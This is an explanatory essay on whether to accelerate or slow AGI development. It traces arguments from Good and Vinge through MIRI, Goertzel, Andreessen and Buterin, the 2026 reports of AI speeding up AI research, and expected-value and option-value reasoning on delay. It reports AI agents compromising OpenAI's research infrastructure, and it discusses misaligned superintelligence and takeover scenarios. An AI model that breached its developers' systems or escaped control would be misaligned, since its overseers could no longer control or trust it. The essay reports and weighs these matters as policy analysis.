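# Should the development of artificial general intelligence be sped up or slowed down when nobody knows whether its outcome will be good?

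## What is the singularity, and what exactly could be sped up or slowed?

The technological singularity is the rapid and hard-to-predict transformation that many researchers expect if artificial intelligence (AI) comes to improve itself and passes human ability. The two milestones on the way are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Researchers usually explain the step from AGI to superintelligence by recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

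A singularity could bring unprecedented cures, wealth and knowledge. It could also end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Nobody knows which will happen, and people who have thought about it for years disagree on whether to speed up AGI development, slow it down or not build AGI at all. Some of that disagreement arises because "speed" can refer to the pace of at least four different things, and one can change without the others.

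### Good, Vinge and the runaway

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good described a runaway increase in machine intelligence as early as 1959, according to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The version people still quote, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

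Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The filmmaker James Barrat points out that people who quote the passage usually drop both this condition and the opening sentence (his *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* prints both in full).

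Good's argument implies that machines would keep getting more intelligent, but not how quickly. One round of redesign might take a day or five years, and if each round needs new chips or long experiments, the "explosion" could be quite slow. Much of the later debate about speed stems from this uncertainty.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied Good's runaway to the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) described a point past which our models of the future stop working because something smarter than us is driving events. He saw four ways to get there: superhumanly intelligent computers, large computer networks that become superhumanly intelligent together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would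 be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Other writers have used the word differently. In the 1950s, John von Neumann used it for accelerating technology in general, and in 2005 the futurist Ray Kurzweil applied it to the pace of technological change across all of human life. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* covers these and several other meanings. The argument about speeding up or slowing down AGI is mostly about Vinge's computer route.

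Vinge also argued that nobody could prevent the event. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, he reasoned, so a law forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Yet he added that people still set the initial conditions, when small actions can have large effects, and admitted that the right action might not be obvious. Much of the present argument is about what that action should be.

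### What it means for the singularity to have a sign

The sign of the singularity is positive if its expected value is higher than the value of a world without it, and negative if it is lower. Expected value is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. In the simplest case there are two outcomes. Let G be the value of the good one, B the value of the bad one, p the probability of the good one, and N the value of a world that never builds AGI. The sign is positive when

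pG + (1 − p)B > N, which is the same as p > (N − B) / (G − B).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that B is 0 and N is 100. If a good singularity is worth 200, its probability must be above 50% for building to be worthwhile. If it is worth 1,000, the probability only has to be above 10%. Two people can therefore agree about the danger but disagree about whether to build, because one expects far more from success. They can also disagree about N. If one of them sets N at 20 because the world without AGI looks doomed anyway, the threshold for the 200-point singularity falls from 50% to 10%.

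Good changed his mind about the sign. His 1965 sentence is a claim about N. Barrat takes it to reflect the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, problems from which only better thinking could save people. In a short autobiographical note for a computing award in 1998, written in the third person, Good said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines from taking over. His account of how the explosion would happen had not changed, but his estimate of p had fallen sharply.

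The novelist David Brin has used "positive singularity" and "negative singularity" as labels for outcomes. The sign, as used here, is a judgment about the odds beforehand, so a gamble with a positive sign can still end badly.

It also leaves the question of speed open. The sign compares building AGI with never building it, but choosing a speed means comparing AGI at one date with AGI at another, or one manner of arrival with another. Someone who thinks the sign is positive may still want to wait, if waiting raises p. Someone who thinks it is negative but agrees with Vinge that AGI is coming regardless can only try to influence when and how it arrives. People in this field have long treated p as something they can change. The Singularity Institute, an early research group on AI risk, declined to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well, reasoning that intervening would be pointless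 if the outcome were fixed.

Hopes for G and fears of B often appear in the same document. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hoped for abundance, a faster-growing economy and new scientific knowledge. It also listed misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption as risks, and named two ways things could go very wrong: a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, or an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, has named cancer, climate change and energy among the problems AGI might help to solve. People who fear misalignment don't usually imagine that AI would hate humans. The Singularity Institute worried that AI systems would be indifferent to humans and might have other uses for the scarce resources humans need to survive.

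Vinge imagined more extreme outcomes, both good and bad. At best, people would become their own successors and live as long as they liked. At worst, they might go extinct or, perhaps more frightening, minds much like ours might survive as single-minded components of larger systems. But he also thought the best case looked much like the worst from some angles, and that the new era might not fit the categories of good and evil. If so, G and B are harder to specify than the formula makes them seem.

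### Four kinds of speed

Most public argument is about when AGI will arrive. Money, talent and compute (the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI) bring that date forward, and withholding them pushes it back. But the world could reach AGI on the same date in very different ways. One commenter on the forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* observed that "ten years to AGI" could describe a decade of steady work, or a decade of no work followed by a sudden build on much better chips.

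The length of the takeoff is a separate quantity. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, defined it as the time between the first AI near human level and AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas. They called a takeoff fast if it lasts months, weeks or days, and slow if it lasts years or decades.

Wide deployment, when the public and the economy use the systems, could also be sped up or slowed. OpenAI's 2023 plan favored early and gradual release, so that people and institutions could adjust while the stakes were low. But capabilities can advance without a public release, because a company can keep a model private and still use it to build the next one. Recursive self-improvement depends on that internal use. Slow release combined with fast internal progress would leave outsiders with the least warning.

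The last kind of speed is the pace of safety research relative to capability research. Capability research makes AI systems more able, and safety research makes them less likely to cause serious harm. This ratio can rise because safety work speeds up or because capability work slows down, so someone can care a great deal about it without having a view on the arrival date. Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?* takes roughly that position and proposes that governments require spending on capability to be matched by spending on safety. OpenAI also wanted the ratio to rise, but called the division between the two kinds of work a false dichotomy, because its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

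The four speeds can be defined separately, but one training run can change several of them at once. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, faced this problem in September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, quotes him as saying that the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defensive systems, and also that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Kahn finds this somewhat contradictory. It would be less so if someone could build the defenses without also building what they defend against, but Pachocki's argument for speed assumes that the defenses require much smarter models.

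### Why a later start is not a slower takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave three reasons for thinking a slow takeoff safer. First, safety researchers don't yet know what form AGI will take, so some of their current work will turn out to be useless. A slow takeoff would give them time to work after that form became clear, which could make their work several times more valuable. Second, concern would spread through society once the danger looked imminent, and might lead to hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. Third, a slow takeoff gives competitors time to catch up, so that no single system dominates. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure whether this is good overall, but it preserves something like the existing balance of power and leaves the world less exposed to the failure of one AI.

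These multipliers are guesses, and the result depends mostly on the "hundreds of times" figure, which requires public concern to turn into competent research before the takeoff is over. Still, the direction seems hard to dispute. But the argument is only about the length of the takeoff and gives no reason for AGI to come later.

The practical advice was that people with a chance to influence events should push for a slow takeoff. Technical safety researchers, however, should mostly prepare for a fast one, because it would leave so little time for safety work that each early contribution would matter more. These recommendations are consistent because a researcher choosing a technical problem can take the scenario as given, while someone choosing a strategy may change how likely that scenario is.

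Cotton-Barratt and Ord's odder example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain. People worried about safety had opposed it because they considered it opaque and hard to control. Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively replied that an opaque system might also be bad at rapidly redesigning itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely, so perhaps safety advocates should prefer it. The example shows how much the aim of a slow takeoff can conflict with other things a cautious person would want, such as AI that people can understand and control.

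Wanting a slow takeoff can even be a reason to build AGI sooner. The forum post on OpenAI's plan quotes a passage that sorts futures into four groups, by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff is fast or slow. Many at the company thought the safest combination was soon and slow. They reasoned that during a long wait, unused compute or ideas build up, creating an "overhang" that allows a sudden jump afterwards. If AGI is built while it still strains the world's supply of chips, it can't jump ahead as easily.

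One commenter objected that if AGI came very soon, companies would still have plenty of room to add compute, which looks like a large overhang rather than a small one. Another suspected the argument was a rationalization and asked why anybody worried about overhang would raise money to make more AI chips, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was doing. Even if that suspicion is fair, it doesn't refute the argument. Whether an early start gives a slower takeoff depends on how chips and algorithms improve in the meantime, so a person who wants a slow takeoff could favor either starting early or waiting.

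### The options in late 2026

The choice is now practical because AI already does part of AI research. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI added that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. On November 5 the evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself. The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building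 AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, nonetheless took the estimate as grounds for an urgent pause or slowdown.

Six broad options are on the table. "Frontier" here means the most capable AI systems in existence and the companies that build them.

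| Option | What it involves | Who can choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | More money, talent and compute for capability research | Companies, funders and researchers; states through subsidies and permits |
| Leave alone | Competition sets the pace | Everyone, by doing nothing |
| Pace | A limit on how fast frontier capabilities improve, without a stop | A company for its own models; a state for companies under its laws; states jointly |
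| Pause | A temporary halt to improving frontier capabilities | The same parties as for pacing |
| Ban until safe | No AGI until developers can show that it is safe | States, and nearly all of them together |
| Shift effort towards safety | People and money move from capability to safety research | Companies, funders, researchers and states |

If AI is speeding up its own development, the pace will keep increasing even if governments do nothing.

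A ban is the hardest option to carry out. It would have to cover every country capable of building AGI, which is Vinge's old objection, and its supporters would have to define what it forbids. Transpolitica's essay on whether to build AGI notes that nobody agrees on which improvements to existing systems would turn them into general intelligence. A cautious ban would therefore prohibit a lot of ordinary AI research.

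Anyone designing a pause or slowdown has to decide whether restricting one model counts if the computing power moves to others. After finding in July 2026 that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it confined its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. The following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. The restriction slowed Astra, but total use in the workloads OpenAI analyzed barely changed.

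Another, more modest aim is to make a pause possible without yet calling for one. Anthropic has taken this position. A company report quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* argues that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development so that alignment research and social institutions can catch up.

A single funder or researcher can't control the pace of the whole field, but can change the ratio of safety work to capability work. A researcher who leaves a capability team for a safety team immediately shifts that ratio a little, but hardly changes when AGI arrives. Even that move may also advance capability, if OpenAI is right that safety and capability often have to advance together.

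## Who has argued for speeding up or slowing down, and why?

### The institute that changed direction

The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, at first tried to bring the singularity closer. In *Sites* (1996), a message to a mailing list, the 17-year-old Eliezer Yudkowsky announced a web page whose "Interim Meaning Of Life" was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Four years later he founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Their goal, according to MIRI's published history, was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

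In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky explains his earlier hurry to build superintelligence by reconstructing an argument he made in 1997. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility drops out of any expected-value calculation and we can act as if life has a meaning. Since humans have failed to discover that meaning, he concluded, they should build a superintelligence that can. He argued that anyone who objects that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity must think either that this would be right or that nothing is right or wrong, in which case they have no grounds for objecting.

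He also had a more practical reason. Many lives were at stake, and weapons based on nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) might arrive before superintelligence and destroy humanity.

The 1997 argument assumes that any sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and be bound by it. Yudkowsky later rejected this because the reasoning that moves an arbitrary mind to act may have nothing to do with what people mean by "right". The down-to-earth reason doesn't depend on that assumption, and people who want to speed up AGI still use versions of it.

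The change of direction, which MIRI dates to between 2000 and 2003, was gradual. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's official purpose in 2000 was already to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described design features meant to make an AI benevolent. But in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalls that he then recommended friendliness only as a precaution. He didn't yet know whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into something as pointless as paperclips.

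Yudkowsky changed his mind while writing a science-fiction story about an imaginary physical effect that forces particular outcomes to happen. He noticed that this effect, natural selection and human intelligence all restrict the future to a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process. Such a process can steer towards any target, and it doesn't need wishes or wisdom to do so. He concluded that his 1997 design would have killed everyone for nothing, leaving behind computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

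In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that he decided to stop in late 2002. Until then he had believed that if humanity survived until the singularity, the singularity would be too smart to go wrong. He had also judged his project against its rivals, but he came to see that even the most careful project could kill everyone if it wasn't careful enough. As he put it, "I was not being graded on a curve." He suspected that AGI researchers could easily imagine a competitor beating them but struggled to imagine their own work causing a catastrophe, which made arguments for speed seem stronger than they were. He resolved not to go ahead until he knew positively that it was safe.

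Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, replied that solving safety first was also risky. He argued that it would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on it would probably lose the race. The group might also miss important problems if it had no concrete AGI design to work on. Another commenter answered that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. That is a good reason for a careful group not to rush, but it doesn't help if a careless group finishes first.

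### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel was trying to build AGI and had once held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute. After he blogged about his project, readers influenced by the institute told him they hoped it would fail, so that it wouldn't kill everybody. He answered in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), which rejects the idea that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race.

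Goertzel couldn't find a clear written argument for this, so he assembled one from four claims:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
- Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could quickly drift into having no respect for them.
- Once AGI reached a certain level, it would be fairly likely to improve itself very fast, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
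- Such a takeoff would probably end badly unless somebody had designed the AGI to be provably friendly.

He agreed that these claims support the conclusion and found the first one reasonably plausible, but he doubted the others. Human values have changed over time and take many forms, which suggested to him that they are robust. He thought a very fast takeoff was possible but very unlikely until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual.

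Goertzel also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. The proof would rest on current physics, which scientists might revise, and on a mathematically precise definition of "safe", which nobody had. He had a design that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. He suspected that any practical AGI would be unpredictable to some degree. If he was right, requiring proof of safety would in practice rule out building AGI.

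Goertzel's alternative was to build simple systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide what to do next, which might be to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies. He objected only to pausing before anyone had systems to learn from. Since then, AI companies have more or less followed the first part of his plan by building increasingly capable systems and studying how they behave, but humanity has not made a collective decision about what to do next.

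Goertzel argued against delaying AGI because people die every day from diseases it might cure, and because unaided human minds may not be able to handle other dangerous technologies. When readers compared his work to the Holocaust, he replied that people who avoided building beneficial AGI because of speculative fears were "killing my grandma". His argument is close to Yudkowsky's down-to-earth reason from the 1990s, and it is strong if delay mostly postpones benefits. But if delay also lowers the chance of catastrophe, the lives lost by waiting have to be weighed against the risk to everyone, including his grandmother.

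The two sides had more in common than their language suggests. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, debated Goertzel in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins by listing what they agreed on, including that involuntary death is bad, that the right technology can avoid it, and that humanity is on a risky course.

### Too far off, or out of anyone's hands

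Some people saw no reason to choose a speed because they thought AGI was a long way off. The philosopher Huw Price had argued in *The New York Times* that the singularity's possible danger made it important, whether or not it was likely enough to deserve study in its own right. Dechter replied in *Is AI scary?* (2013) that, as someone who had spent many months working on an AI algorithm, he was "not remotely worried". WGBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015) called the singularity a fantasy, arguing that the intelligence shown by Siri or the chess computer Deep Blue belonged to the people who made them, and that nobody had yet built anything as intelligent as an amoeba.

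People who worked with AI at the time had good reason to be unimpressed by it. If AGI is many decades away, slowing down now gives up benefits to avoid a danger that later generations will understand much better. But this argument depends on how advanced AI is, and is much harder to make now that AI does part of AI research. It also assumes that preparing for AGI takes less time than building it, which Legg had doubted.

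Others think AGI matters enormously but that nobody can change its pace. Vinge thought so because of competition. Goertzel called AGI "near-inevitable" and wrote that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress, whatever he did with his own career. Yet he also thought that avoiding AGI development would be an extremely bad idea, which is hard to reconcile with inevitability, because if nobody can affect the pace, there is no more reason to push AGI forward than to hold it back. Perhaps, like Vinge, he thought people could still influence how AGI arrives, since he wanted them to develop it responsibly.

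### Six months, or as fast as possible

The success of ChatGPT brought this argument to a much larger public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Laboratories were to use the pause to agree on shared safety rules. The letter's central reason was that advanced AI needed careful planning and management and was not getting them. It also warned of an "out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful digital minds (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023).

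Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter by the morning of March 29. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The total later passed 30,000. The letter's request was narrower than many people assumed. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that it did not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market.

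The leading laboratories did not pause, and Musk launched his own AI company the same year. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It didn't mention the pace of development, so they could sign it and keep building. People still dispute whether it makes sense to warn of extinction while building frontier AI, especially in Anthropic's case.

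Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued in a June 2023 essay that fears that AI would kill people were baseless, since AI has no goals and "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He thought the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI and use it to control populations around the world. He accepted that AI would make cybercrime and other harmful acts easier, but thought people could use AI to defend themselves (Fortune, 2023).

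If Andreessen is right that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, it follows fairly naturally that AI would be a powerful tool and the main question would be who has it. But Yudkowsky has worried since 2002 about optimization, and a system can steer the world towards a harmful result without being alive or wanting anything, so Andreessen's point doesn't answer him.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October, Andreessen (2023) endorsed accelerationism, which he defined as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He argued that technology is the only lasting source of growth, because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited, and that markets and technology reinforce each other. He also described AI as a universal problem solver that can prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics. He concluded that any slowing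 of AI would allow preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder".

The encyclopedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* describes Andreessen's essay as a manifesto for "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a loose online movement whose supporters want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. Some supporters don't share Andreessen's reasons and care more about intelligence spreading through the universe than about what happens to humans.

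A critic in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI might end. The first point is weaker than it looks, because although nobody behind the 2023 letter wanted to hold up medical research, a pause on the most capable general models would also delay whatever doctors and scientists could have done with them. The second is the real problem for Andreessen, who counts the deaths that delay would cause but not those that speed might cause. That is justified only if he is sure that AI is safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence weighs both risks.

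Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took a position between the two camps in his essay *My techno-optimism*, published a month after the manifesto. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually does a lot of harm. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions because it could replace humans as the most capable minds on the planet. He proposed "d/acc", where the d stands mainly for "defensive". He argued that societies should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. This is a form of differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

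Defensive acceleration doesn't require choosing whether to speed up or slow down technology as a whole, and almost everyone in this debate could support better vaccines. It offers less guidance on AGI, because a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them. And if defenses require much smarter models, as OpenAI's Pachocki argued, defensive acceleration begins to resemble accelerating AI in general.

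### From a pause to a ban

By 2020 MIRI's leaders had come to doubt that their own research, or anyone else's, would solve alignment in time. From 2023 they put much of their effort into public warnings. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

They argue that developers train modern AI rather than designing it piece by piece, so nobody can choose its goals precisely. A superintelligence whose goals differed from ours would reshape the world to suit them. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with builders who have nothing against ants but put up a skyscraper where there used to be an ant heap. They also argue that the first serious failure would kill everyone, so people could not learn from it as they do with bridges and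 aircraft.

From this MIRI concludes that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until somebody solves alignment, and its staff have drafted an international agreement to do so. In the formula for the sign of the singularity, Yudkowsky and Soares put the probability of a good outcome close to zero for AI built with anything like present methods, so even an enormous benefit hardly affects the result. Their conclusion depends heavily on this estimate. Someone who gives their argument, say, a 20% chance of being right will be alarmed but may still prefer something less drastic, such as the pacing plan of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

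A month after the book, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and control it (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). They include Wozniak and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Unlike the 2023 letter, the Statement sets no end date, but it covers only superintelligence, so less capable AI could continue to advance.

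Critics mostly said a ban was unworkable. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that acting alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose head had announced a road map to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

The public seems to favor caution. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at that institute, say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated this, but that May 2023 poll found something different, that 61% of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity. Earlier polling found about 60% support for the six-month pause, and in a 2023 YouGov poll 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.

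The 64% shows that accelerationists can't assume the public is behind them, but it doesn't measure how many respondents would still agree if waiting meant a later cure for cancer or a Chinese lead. "Not until it's safe" is an attractive condition for almost any technology, and respondents give up nothing by agreeing with it.

### What the two sides actually disagree about

People in this debate often accuse their opponents of having the wrong values, saying they don't care about the dying or are gambling with everyone's lives. In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested whether the disagreement actually comes from differing values.

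The researchers analyzed episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews popular with AI researchers and executives, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's statements about AI risk into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises, and a third model combined the results. The models then labeled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgment or a definition. The process produced 1,943 conclusions. For three debates, on existential risk, jobs and human relationships, the researchers also grouped arguments that relied on the same causal story, which gave 143 mechanisms. Seventy of these concern existential risk, 38 of them optimistic and 32 pessimistic.

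To find where people part, the models compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all. In 82% of them the two conclusions really did contradict each other. (For jobs it was only 37%, and for relationships 26%.) The models then looked for "root" disagreements, those that don't depend on some other disagreement. If people disagreed equally about everything they mentioned, each kind of premise would make up the same share of the roots as of the arguments. It didn't:

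| Kind of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides argue mostly about what will happen and how the world works. The most common reason for pessimism, given by 12 speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence will pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Optimists reply that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence (10 speakers), or that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because it is designed by people and didn't evolve. Andreessen made a version of the second argument in 2023.

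Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but their check did not cover the later step in which models classified the disagreements. Speakers also leave values unstated more often than other premises, so the models had to infer many of them. Koçak and colleagues point out that an earlier project, in which opposing experts worked together for months, also traced the dispute to forecasts and causal models.

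The study is about risk, but people who agree about the risk can still disagree about speed. Suppose two people both think that waiting ten years would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. One may accept the wait for the sake of future generations, while the other may reject it because too many people alive today would die in the meantime. Comparing optimists with pessimists would not reveal this disagreement about values.

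The study pairs Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and an optimist, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree on the main factual questions in the dispute, which are whether AI will become more capable slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one. Evidence about the pace of progress is already coming in, but evidence about containment is harder to get because recovering from small failures may not show whether people could recover from one caused by a superintelligent system.

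## If nobody knows whether the outcome will be good, what follows for speed?

People who can't tell whether the optimists or the pessimists are right still have to choose how fast to develop artificial general intelligence. Knowing whether the singularity would be good or bad on balance wouldn't be enough to decide, because the odds of a good outcome may change while they wait.

### Whether, when and by how much

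Suppose a good outcome is worth +100, a bad one −100 and a world without AGI 0. If AGI built today has a 60% chance of ending badly, its expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, which is worse than not building it. If ten years of work would cut that chance to 30%, AGI built then has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = +40. So a person can consistently oppose building AGI now and favor building it eventually.

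Those figures don't include any loss from the ten-year delay. Waiting does cause some loss, if only because people who die in the meantime miss the benefits. If the good outcome loses one point for each year of delay, it is worth 90 after ten years.

| Chance of a bad outcome now | Chance in ten years | Value of building now | Value of building in ten years | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | −20 | +33 | Wait |
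| 40% | 30% | +20 | +33 | Wait |
| 40% | 40% | +20 | +14 | Build now |
| 60% | 60% | −20 | −24 | Never build |

If the danger falls from 40% to 30% over the ten years, waiting is better even though the expected outcome is already positive today. If it stays at 40%, nobody learns anything in that time and the delay loses six points.

Most people who can affect AGI can only move its date a little, so its total expected value matters less to them than how fast the danger falls with delay. In the case where the danger falls from 40% to 30%, at one percentage point a year, each year of delay adds about 2 points of expected value, because good and bad outcomes are 200 points apart. The delay also takes one point off a good outcome that has a 60% chance of happening, which lowers the expected value by 0.6. The net gain is about 1.4 points a year, and delay would be worthwhile as long as the danger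 fell by more than 0.3 percentage points a year. The total of +20 doesn't enter into this calculation. Bostrom uses a comparison of this kind in his paper on timing to find the best launch date.

A small delay and a large one can also have opposite effects. If safety research needs eight years to produce useful results, a one-year pause loses 0.6 points and gains nothing, while a ten-year pause is well worth having. Two people could agree on every number here and still disagree about a six-month pause because one of them expects it to lead to a longer one.

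### The value of being able to say no later

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make AGI safer, provided people learn more about the danger in the meantime.

In the earlier case where the chance of a bad outcome stays at 40%, waiting was worth 14 points without further study. If ten years of study would reveal for certain whether AGI will go well, people would build it only if the answer was yes. Waiting would then give a 60% chance of 90 points and a 40% chance of 0, for an average of 54. The difference of 40 points is the option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open while information is on its way.

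Economists have studied this problem for land and forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development with uncertain future costs and benefits. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners in such cases often compare the options as if the average future were certain. Henry proved that this leads them to make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't dislike risk.

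In the AGI example, a planner who works with averages mistakenly builds now, because they value waiting at 14 and building now at 20. Waiting is worth 54 once its option value of 40 is included. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the correction as a shadow tax on development equal to the option value, which here means subtracting 40 points from the value of building now.

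Irreversibility alone does not rule out going ahead. Arrow and Fisher thought it reduced the benefits of doing so, which a planner should then weigh against the costs as usual. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a matching rule for business investment: commit once deferring costs more than the information from waiting is worth. If ten years of delay shrank the good outcome to 30 points instead of 90, waiting would be worth only 18 even if it brought perfect knowledge, so building now would be better.

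The argument for delay also assumes that someone will act on what is learned. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that the option to postpone has value only if waiting yields information and the decision-maker can still change course in response. A government that intends to build AGI whatever the research shows gains no option value from the research. Delay can also close options. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that reversibility is a matter of degree and that people who wait sometimes miss the chance to act effectively.

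The most important limit is that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information arrives whether or not anybody develops the land. Critics objected that sometimes the only way to learn is to develop, and Fisher and Hanemann conceded that this strengthens the case for some development. Their example was oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. But they thought most environmental questions were different, since biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting down the forest. They also asked how much development it takes to learn. If drilling one small well is enough to find out, the need for information doesn't justify building the whole oil field.

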